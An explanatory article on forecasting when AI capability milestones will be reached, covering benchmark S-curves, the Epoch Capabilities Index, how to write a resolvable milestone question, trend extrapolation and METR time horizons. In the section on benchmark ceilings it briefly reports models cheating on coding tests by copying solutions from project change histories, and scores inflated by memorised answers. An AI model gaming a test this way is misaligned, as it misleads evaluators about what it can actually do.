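# Forecasting when AI capability milestones will be reached, and whether breakthroughs cluster once a first barrier falls

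## Capability milestones and the two questions about their timing

Forecasting AI capability milestones means estimating when an AI system will first do something specific that no AI system has done yet, such as reach a given score on an exam, prove a famous conjecture or do a freelance job well enough for a client to pay for it. A *capability milestone* is a specific achievement together with a test for when a system has reached it. "Human-level AI" becomes a milestone only when someone attaches such a test, whereas "90% on this set of problems" already includes one.

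Academics survey AI researchers about when they expect milestones to be reached. Members of the public use prediction markets and Metaculus, a forecasting website, to put probabilities on outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts, and two research organisations, Epoch AI and METR, measure new models and track the trends. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND, say that officials need these results to set national policy, investors to allocate capital and laboratory leaders to plan research. They advise decision-makers to tie their plans to concrete triggers. For example, plans that assume slow progress would need revision once AI systems can finish software projects of several weeks on their own. A forecast of when that will happen helps a ministry judge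 how long its present plan is likely to hold.

### Four kinds of milestone

The most familiar kind of milestone is a score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. One example is a score of 90% on Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reached about 75%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 13 points higher, just short of the milestone. OpenAI's next-generation model, GPT-6 Astra, passed it with 98%, according to its launch page.

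A milestone can also be a level on an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026, was the first model to reach the 160 milestone, with a score of 161.7.

Some milestones are single events, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had found a proof, and released it as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, according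 to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out four checks that an AI-written Lean proof ought to pass eight days before the announcement, and that the endorsers went through them one by one. Because a proof is either complete or not, forecasters have no series of improving scores from which to extrapolate when one will be found.

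The remaining kind of milestone is the completion of real work. The Remote Labor Index collects paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with one that a paid professional made. When the index came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5. A milestone of this kind might be matching or beating the professional on half of the projects, or meeting a standard that an employer already applies to staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Two of the six hold the top places on the ECI, so a forecaster who is right about one of these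 milestones can be badly wrong about another.

For scores and index levels, forecasters follow the *frontier*, the best result any publicly released model has achieved by a given date. The frontier never falls, and it rises in steps. In Epoch AI's analysis of the ECI frontier, which uses data from 1 September 2026, Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June. Developers released about twenty more models by mid-August, but the best of them, Claude Opus 5, reached 161.6, so the frontier did not move during those two months.

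### Why a score between 0 and 100% follows an S-curve

A percentage cannot rise for ever, and it does not rise evenly on the way up either. The reason is easiest to see with a single task. *Messier* (2026), a large collection of AI agents' results across benchmarks, uses a standard formula from the theory of testing, the Rasch model. *Messier* (2026) gives the chance that a model of ability θ completes a task of difficulty β as

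1 / (1 + e^(β − θ)).

The chance is close to zero when ability is far below difficulty, exactly one half when the two are equal, and close to one when ability is far above difficulty.

A benchmark score is roughly the average of such chances over all the tasks. While a model is weak, nearly every task is out of its reach, and a gain in ability hardly shows. Once ability enters the range where most of the tasks lie, the same gain brings many of them within reach together. After that only the hardest few remain, and the curve flattens again. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fit one such curve to each whole benchmark:

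score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the steepness, which depends on how widely the tasks spread in difficulty. If α is 1, for example, a one-unit gain in capability raises the score from 1.8% to 4.7% when the model starts four units below the benchmark's difficulty, from 38% to 62% when it starts half a unit below, and from 95.3% to 98.2% when it starts three units above.

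The pattern appears in FrontierMath Tier 4 scores when we compare them with each model's ECI, which has no upper limit. Lee reports the ECI for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| Model | ECI | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | below 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | about 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 98% |

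Each additional point of ECI corresponds to at least seven points of FrontierMath score between the top two rows, but only about three further down the table. The columns are not independent, because FrontierMath is one of the benchmarks Epoch uses in its statistical work, but no single benchmark has enough weight in the index to produce that difference.

Real curves do not always run from 0% to 100%. Ho and colleagues note that random guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and that errors in a benchmark can keep even a perfect model from scoring 100%. They also concede that a single number for capability is a simplification. For example, Claude models did better than the formula predicts on one coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

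A benchmark reaches *saturation* at the flat top of the curve, where the best models score so near the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates them. This can happen well short of 100%. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic regarded GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, as saturated at 94%. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, dropped the test from its combined index in September 2026 for the same reason. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, while Ho and colleagues describe saturation within years or even months.

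The flat bottom misleads people more. Two models can both score 0% on a benchmark while one is far more capable than the other, and a reader who sees only the zeros will conclude that there has been no progress. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) points out that a straight line through very low scores can put the saturation date decades or even centuries away, and that benchmark scores have repeatedly not followed straight lines. Even a steady rise in capability should produce a long stretch near zero followed by a sudden climb, so the climb isn't evidence that progress has sped up.

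### When a milestone falls, and what falls with it

A capability milestone raises two questions about timing. The first is when it will be reached, which can be answered with a date or with the probability of reaching it by a given date. The second is whether reaching it makes further successes come sooner. People ask this second question in two senses, which require different evidence.

Further successes after a first breakthrough can mean either that other developers match the same feat or that someone succeeds at other tasks. As an example of the first, OpenAI passed an ECI of 160 with GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, and Anthropic passed it with Fable 5 on 9 June, 47 days later. As an example of the second, if the Riemann hypothesis is proved, someone may ask whether the next great conjecture will be proved sooner as a result, whoever proves it.

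Either way, the claim is that successes *cluster*, meaning that they lie closer together in time than a stated model of independent progress predicts. The comparison with a model matters because successes also fall close together for ordinary reasons. Suppose two developers both advance at 14 ECI points a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for the frontier since September 2024, and one is two points behind the other. That is the gap Lee reports between GPT-6 Astra, at 166, and Claude Fable 5.1, at 164. The follower will reach any given score about 52 days after the leader, even if it learns nothing from the leader's success. This is enough to explain the 47-day gap at ECI 160.

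Successes on other tasks can also cluster without one causing another. Scores on benchmarks of similar difficulty start rising steeply at about the same time, because the same rise in general capability drives all of them. Release dates bring the successes even closer together, because a company may improve a model for months but outsiders record every gain on launch day. OpenAI, for example, announced GPT-6 Astra's scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench together on one page. Different developers can also launch models close together. Sarma and colleagues count four leading laboratories that released major models within 25 days at the end of 2025, each briefly taking top positions on benchmarks before the next overtook it.

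The claim that one success caused another is stronger, because it means the second would have come later, or not at all, without the first. This could happen if, for example, rivals copy a published method, a proof supplies a tool for the next proof, or news that something is possible attracts effort and money, which is the lesson often drawn from the four-minute mile. The dates of the successes alone cannot establish that any of these happened.

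The arrival of *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, shows how hard the cases are to separate. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. By the end of February 2025, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had all released their own. OpenAI's success may have prompted the others to start, or they may already have been developing similar models with the same chips and published research, and would have released them that winter anyway. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing when each project began and what changed after September, which the release dates don't show.

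Small counts make clustering even harder to judge. When the Riemann proof passed its checks, 新智元 observed that three of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, had now been solved, and suggested that the other four might be only a matter of time. The three are the Poincaré conjecture, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture without AI in 2002 and 2003, more than twenty years before the other two were solved, so his proof is not evidence of a recent cluster. The remaining two solutions may well reflect the same rise in AI capability, which would be a good reason to expect more such proofs but would not show that either solution hastened the other.

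A first success can help a forecaster predict when later milestones will be reached, even if it does not cause them. If a general rise in capability is driving a whole group of milestones, reaching one is evidence that the rest are nearer than they seemed. Someone who wants to change the dates also needs to know what causes the later successes. Withholding a method slows rivals only if they would have copied it, so it would not slow a rival who is working independently and is seven weeks behind. Sarma and colleagues make a related complaint about forecasts in general, which is that a 20% chance of some event gives a decision-maker little idea whether a particular action would change that chance.

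### A running example: when will the ECI reach 190?

An ECI of 190, which no model has reached, can serve as an example for both questions, from a first estimate to a later revision. It is 40 points above GPT-5, twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which developers closed in under fourteen months. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra led at 166, 24 points short of the milestone. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top places.

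The index suits this purpose because it has no ceiling, so a steady rise in capability need not flatten into an S-curve as it would on a single test. Epoch AI also publishes a dated record of the models that set each new high. However, a score of 190 does not correspond to any particular job or discovery. Old scores can also shift a little when new results are added, because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks jointly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the 1 September data and 162 in Lee's later comparison. At 14 points a year, that difference equals more than three weeks of progress, enough to change the recorded date of crossing 190 when a model scores close to it.

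## Writing a milestone question that can be settled

Two forecasters can agree about how fast AI is improving and still give very different dates if they have different events in mind. To prevent this, the question's writer has to specify, before anyone forecasts, the test and its version, the score required, who runs the test, what the model may use, whether unreleased models qualify and what settles a dispute. Any of these choices can move the date by months, and some determine whether the event can happen at all.

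### The test and its version

A test can change while keeping the same name. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI replaced FrontierMath with a corrected version. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which together make up 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked in much the same order on the corrected version but scored higher across the board. A question about "90% on FrontierMath" that didn't specify the version could therefore resolve "yes" earlier on the second version than on the first, even with the same models.

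A new version of a test can also change how fast scores appear to grow. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that METR had measured on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its test. A doubling on the old version corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. A trend that doubled every six months on version 1.0 would therefore double about every five months on version 1.1, so a forecaster who joins the two series without converting them can mistake the change of test for a change in the rate of progress.

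Publishers also abandon tests. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July it withdrew that recommendation too because, as it explains in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, its reviewers judged about 30% of the tasks broken. Anyone who had followed the February advice was left with a question about a discredited test. A question should name the version of the test and state how it will be settled if the publisher corrects or withdraws that version.

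### A threshold below the true ceiling

Errors in a test's answer key lower the highest score that a perfect model can get. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) contains enough detail to estimate that maximum. In each task, a model must fix a fault in real software, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Engineers reviewed the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some hidden tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description left out.

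If no honest solution can pass those 82 tasks, the ceiling is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Suppose the question's writer wants a model to solve a share q of the sound tasks, and a share f of all tasks is broken. The threshold should then be

q × (1 − f).

Solving 95% of the sound tasks would give a score of 0.95 × 0.836, or 79.4% of all tasks. The best score was already 80.9% when OpenAI published its review. A forecaster who set the threshold at 95% of all tasks would have required a score that no model could legitimately reach.

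The share of broken tasks is uncertain. OpenAI's estimate of 30% for SWE-Bench Pro implies a ceiling of 70%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable, implying a ceiling of 76–85%. Yet NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that models had reached 80.3%. A score can exceed the estimated ceiling because some broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, and because models can cheat. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* says some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. It is safer to set the threshold below the lowest credible ceiling, or to count only tasks that reviewers have checked.

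Luck can also delay or hasten the date a milestone is reached, especially on a small test. FrontierMath Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so Claude Fable 5's 88% corresponds to 36 correct answers. One more would have crossed the 90% milestone in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which did cross it, was still unreleased on 1 September. In the other direction, a model that solves such problems 85% of the time has about a one-in-four chance of getting at least 37 right in a single run. If three such models come out, the chance that at least one does so is about 57%. Requiring a model's average over several runs to reach 90% makes an accidental crossing less likely.

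### What leaked questions do to a score

A model trained on a test's questions and answers can reproduce the answers without working them out. To check for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about SWE-bench Verified tasks. All three reproduced details of some official fixes, and Google's model did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that reviewers had considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a setting that appears in the software's later release notes but not in the task description.

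If leaks explain all 31 successes, they added 6.2 percentage points to the score. The best score had risen by slightly less in the preceding six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

In general, if a model would honestly score s and has memorised a random share m of the tasks, its score becomes

s + m(1 − s).

A model that would score 70% without memorising any tasks scores 73% if it has memorised a tenth of them. On a test where the record rises by one point a month, as it did on SWE-bench Verified, the milestone then appears to be reached three months early.

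### Who runs the test, and with what resources

Developers and outside testers can publish very different scores for the same model. OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each included two FrontierMath scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, someone from Epoch AI reported that o3-mini had scored 11% in Epoch's own run. The commenter did not know how OpenAI got the higher scores, but suggested it might have used extreme amounts of computation, extra tools or a majority vote among many answers. A question about reaching 25% would have resolved "yes" on OpenAI's higher scores and stayed open on Epoch's. Whose run counts also matters because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, as Epoch AI discloses.

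Epoch AI has since built a test that holds resources fixed. Adamczewski (2026) explains in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the test was needed because nobody had systematically tried different models on the same open problems, so nobody knew when models first became able to solve them. The test consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for difficulty and interest. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 and 72 hours of working time, and must write its proof or disproof in Lean so a computer can check it.

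Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures under these rules, and that the other four models tested settled none. Epoch then gave the same model larger budgets and more attempts, which brought its total to five. Outsiders were also working on the problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had settled 17 by 29 October.

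| What counts as success | Settled, out of 68 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Official run: one attempt, $300, 72 hours | 2 | 3% |
| Any attempt by Epoch AI up to 1 September | 5 | 7% |
| Any solution by anyone up to 29 October | 17 | 25% |

A question about "solving 5% of FrontierMath Erdős by 1 September" has opposite answers in the first two rows. The extra attempts brought the total cost to more than $220,000, against roughly $20,000 for the official run. The number of attempts also affects the chance of success. GPT-6 Astra proved one conjecture in one of three tries. If that is its true success rate, allowing three attempts instead of one raises its chance of a proof from 33% to 70%.

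A dollar limit also loosens over time, because each price cut lets a model work longer for $300. FrontierMath's main tiers set a limit of one million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), which avoids this effect but lets the cost vary between models. Internet access also matters. For another set of unsolved problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) allows web search and four runs per problem, so a model might succeed under those rules and fail under the stricter Erdős rules.

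### Whether unreleased models count

AI companies can use their models before the public can, and sometimes the public gets a different one. In 2025 Google announced that a model had reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* notes that the version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Google then released was a "variation" of that model. Forecasts about Google's best system and about what customers can use would have needed different dates.

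Counting only public models lets outsiders repeat the test, but it records success late. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, produced its first two Erdős solutions before it was released. Including unreleased models gives a date closer to when the capability first existed, but it means relying on what companies choose to announce.

### What settles a dispute

Human graders can disagree about whether an answer is right. In June 2026, mathematicians graded AI answers to ten research problems in the second round of First Proof. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reported that the best model got "six or seven" basically right. If a milestone question had set the threshold at seven, this result could not have settled it.

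A computer check removes most of that doubt. For the Erdős problems, a program called Comparator accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the stated conjecture from permitted assumptions. But a question that requires a Lean proof may stay open long after mathematicians have accepted the result. When an OpenAI model solved Erdős's unit distance problem, its proof took 18 pages, according to Epoch AI. A later version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the short proof cited.

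The check is also useful only if the formal statement captures the intended problem. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems, excludes Vaught's conjecture for this reason. The conjecture implies that a certain infinite count never has a size between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. The available formal version followed trivially from the continuum hypothesis, which assumes that no such sizes exist. Anyone allowed to assume the hypothesis could have proved the formal version without learning anything about the conjecture.

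The question also needs a rule for counting solved conjectures. The 68 Erdős conjectures come from 65 numbered problems. One problem is to find how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. It appears as three conjectures, one for each remaining candidate answer. Proving one of these would disprove the other two, so a single proof would settle all three and add more than four percentage points to the score.

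### "When will AI solve research mathematics?"

This question could refer to the first important theorem proved by an AI system, to most open problems, or to the day universities stop hiring mathematicians. On the first reading it is already out of date. Bloom estimated that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of the calibre he selected before the test even began. A version that people could settle might read:

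> On what date will a developer first publicly release an AI model that settles at least half of the eligible problems in FrontierMath Erdős, in an official run by Epoch AI under its September 2026 rules? The rules allow one attempt per conjecture, $300 at the model's standard prices, 72 hours of working time and no internet access, and Comparator must accept every proof. A problem is eligible if nobody had published a solution before the model's training data cutoff. A problem that appears as several conjectures counts once, and only when the model has settled all of them. The date is the day of public release, even if Epoch AI runs the test later. The question is void if fewer than 30 problems are eligible or Epoch AI stops running the test.

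The eligibility rule keeps out leaked solutions, but it also makes the test harder over time, because people and AI systems tend to solve the easier problems first. Suppose a model could settle 20 of the 68 conjectures, including all 17 that now have solutions. It would have scored 29% in August 2026. A later model of equal ability, trained on data that includes those solutions, could earn credit for only three of the remaining 51, or 6%. A forecaster therefore has to predict how quickly others will solve the problems, as well as how quickly AI will improve.

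The rewritten question is also narrower than the original. As Epoch AI acknowledges, the Erdős problems do not represent all of mathematics, and writing a Lean proof is an extra burden.

The ECI milestone is reached on the day a developer publicly releases the first model that Epoch AI scores at 190 or higher. The score that counts is the one in the first ECI table that includes the model, and later recalculations do not change the date. The scale must keep its present reference points.

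### How long a test stays useful

A question about 2028 needs a test that can still tell models apart in 2028. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks to see which ones last. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that maximum, they call the benchmark stagnant, since a new kind of model might still score higher.

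Their index starts with the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅. They divide it by the gap's standard error, SE, a measure of how much it would vary by chance:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and S = e^(−R²).

S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores run from 98.2% to 99.2%. The standard error is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and S is 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation.

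That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the noise. They treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. If all 500 questions count, the index for MATH-500 drops from 0.92 to about 0.14. Only 18% of all benchmarks in the sample stay in the same one of five saturation bands after this change, although their order barely moves. The index also doesn't account for how close scores are to the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 even though its top models score only about 79%. The ranking of benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than the finding that nearly half are saturated.

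Akhtar and colleagues compared 14 properties of the benchmarks. Age and the number of test questions predicted saturation most consistently. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference too small to be statistically significant by itself. Tests with more questions were less saturated, but this is partly due to the formula, in which more questions mean less noise.

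Tests did not reliably last longer when they required open-ended answers instead of multiple choice, varied their wording or kept their questions private. The privacy finding rests on only four private benchmarks, so it is weak evidence against keeping questions secret, which may still prevent leaks. Multilingual tests looked more durable mainly because they were younger. Tests written by experts did hold up better at comparable ages, though Akhtar and colleagues could not fully separate that advantage from age. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, estimates that the science test GPQA, which experts wrote and cross-checked at unusual expense in 2023, lasted two years.

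Saturated tests may still provide some information, because two models can reach the same right answer in different ways. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions selected tasks that the three strongest models of one half-year had all solved. They had an AI judge compare pairs of transcripts, both with correct answers, and used the comparisons to predict how newer models would do on harder tasks. A baseline that assumed every new model was as good as the average older one had 5.3 times as much error as these predictions.

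That baseline is easy to beat when models keep improving, and the advantage was statistically clear only in coding and cybersecurity, not in science or mathematics. In early 2025, judges calibrated on older models also greatly underrated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models. The method can help a forecaster follow progress after the scores have stopped moving, but a judge's estimate would be a poor way to settle a question, especially when a new type of model appears.

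### When the record cannot support a forecast

A precise question can still lack the data needed to answer it. Costa set out to forecast capability milestones from a record of dated events, measuring progress by *training compute*, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The record covered 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. To relate compute to capability, Costa needed systems with both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, but only seven had both. Developers had kept the weights of 27 systems private, and 19 of those had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. The other 35 systems had downloadable weights and known compute, but none had a time horizon. Costa abandoned the forecast and published an audit of the evidence instead.

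Version changes made matters worse because they could hide a change of scale. With only six or seven systems measured on both an old test and its successor, Costa could reliably detect a change only if it was about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% change would take roughly 23 to 31 systems. METR's test also supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results, so an error in its method, or in a task suite that the best models have nearly exhausted, would affect most of the evidence. Repeated measurements from one programme are less likely to expose such an error than measurements from separate programmes.

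Costa's sample is selective, so these proportions may not hold for all AI systems. Costa asks forecasters to publish the exact target, the test version, the model's tools and budget, any missing data, how far their sources depend on one another, and a plan for checking the method against past results. The lack of compute figures rules out only forecasts that use compute to measure progress. Forecasters can instead plot scores against release dates, which are public for almost every model, though the version changes and the reliance on METR would still be problems.

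## Extrapolating a trend to a date

The simplest way to forecast a score is to draw a line through past records and find the date at which it reaches the milestone. This takes six steps:

1. Choose a scale on which progress has been roughly steady.
2. Keep the models that set a new record when they came out, and drop the rest.
3. Fit a straight line, y = c + m·t, to their scores y and release dates t.
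4. Extend the line beyond the last model.
5. Solve for the date. The line reaches a milestone y* at t = (y* − c) / m.
6. Attach an interval that shows how far off the date could be.

The choice of scale matters most, because a straight line through percentages fails once the S-curve bends. Forecasters often avoid this by using either the ECI or METR's time horizon. The ECI has risen in a nearly straight line since late 2024. METR's time horizon has grown by repeated doubling, so forecasters plot its logarithm, which rises in a straight line when the doublings come at regular intervals.

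The second step discards every model that didn't set a record, which removes most of the data. Epoch AI fitted its September 2026 trend for reasoning models to just 13 of them, because small, cheap models are little help in predicting when the best one will cross a threshold. GPT-5 Pro counts as a record because it scored 150.3 against GPT-5's 150.0, but its 90% interval runs from 148.9 to 152.5, so the record may be due to measurement error. Because the fit includes only records, a period without new ones doesn't lower the trend line. On 1 September the line stood at 165.2, although the highest score had not risen above 162.5 for twelve weeks.

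### Putting models that never shared a test on one scale

The ECI uses the same S-curve that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it out in a form equivalent to

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, or ECI (C in the earlier formula), b is the benchmark's difficulty (D) and a is the benchmark's slope (α). As before, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

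Epoch AI illustrates the effect of the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles. The last row of the table converts ECI points into time at 14.2 points a year, the rate of the September trend.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope a | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
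| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
| Time needed on the September trend | about 29 months | about 11 months |

The formula also lets us compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model took only an easy test and scored 50%, while a new model took only a hard test and scored 73%. A third model took both, and scored 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the third model's 88% puts it 20 points above the easy test's difficulty. The old model's 50% puts it exactly at that difficulty, so the third model is 20 points ahead of it. On the hard test, the third model is 10 points below the test's difficulty and the new model is 10 points above it. The new model is therefore 20 points ahead of the third model and 40 points ahead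 of the old one.

Nobody knows the slopes beforehand either, so Epoch AI estimates every ability, difficulty and slope together. The current fit covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Scores near 0% or 100% are of little use for linking tests, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The method doesn't force the ECI to rise steadily over time, because the fit doesn't use release dates.

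The formula does not determine the scale of ability and difficulty. Adding ten to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing the ECI scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between them.

This affects forecasts of high scores. If new test results led Epoch AI to estimate that the gap between the two fixed models was a tenth narrower than it had thought, every other gap would become larger by comparison. A model at 166 would move up to 167.8 even if its own results were unchanged. The shift grows with a model's distance above GPT-5, so a model at 190 would move up even more.

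### From the index back to a single benchmark

A forecaster can run the formula in the other direction to predict the score on one benchmark. The September trend reaches 169.95 on 1 January 2027. On WeirdML, a model with that ECI should score about 88%, because 0.08 × (169.95 − 145.4) is 1.96 and the S-curve turns 1.96 into 88%. To find when a score s should be reached, first work out the ability it requires:

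θ = b + ln(s / (1 − s)) / a.

For 90% on WeirdML this comes to 172.9, which the trend reaches in the middle of March 2027.

The conversion adds error even when the ECI is known exactly, because models with the same ECI can have different strengths. In data that Epoch AI published in 2025, o3 and GPT-5 mini, both set to think for longer, had ECIs of 144.3 and 144.1. They scored 84% and 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice exam in competition mathematics, but 10% and 20% on FrontierMath.

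### METR's time horizon

METR's scale starts from the time people need. For most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a logistic curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as the human time rises. The curve can be written as

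chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(ln h − ln t))),

where t is the time a human expert needs, k is the steepness and h is the model's time horizon, at which the chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours or can do everything a person can do in that time. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

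Requiring higher reliability makes the horizon much shorter. If k is 0.8, for example, a model that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks will succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 21 minutes. If horizons double every 131 days, the same model family will take two and a half doublings, or about eleven more months, to reach 80% reliability on two-hour tasks.

The doubling time depends on the version of the test and the period covered. For version 1.1, METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-tested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The table shows the doubling times in days, with confidence intervals where METR reports them.

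| Models released | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The figures in the first row agree partly because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and reused their old results in the version 1.1 trend. For later models, the new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The estimated pace of AI progress since 2023 rose by about a fifth, mainly because the tasks had changed.

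To see what this does to a date, take a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. In METR's version 1.1 announcement, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. If horizons double every d days, the wait from there is

d × log₂(target horizon / starting horizon),

which is almost exactly five doublings. With the 89-day doubling time the month-long horizon arrives in February 2027, with 131 days in September 2027, and with 196 days in July 2028. The forecaster's choice of which years to include moves the date by seventeen months.

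METR could not confirm such a milestone with its present tasks. Since 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Measuring a horizon requires enough tasks that the model fails, and METR acknowledged when it launched version 1.1 that the newest models already failed relatively few. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, its curve crosses 50% at a length where there are few tasks, so a handful of extra successes can move the crossing a long way.

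The human times are also least certain for long tasks. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the other 26. If its estimates were double the true times for the tasks that determine a model's horizon, the horizon would also be double its true value. On the trend since 2023, in which horizons double every 131 days, that error would overstate progress by 131 days.

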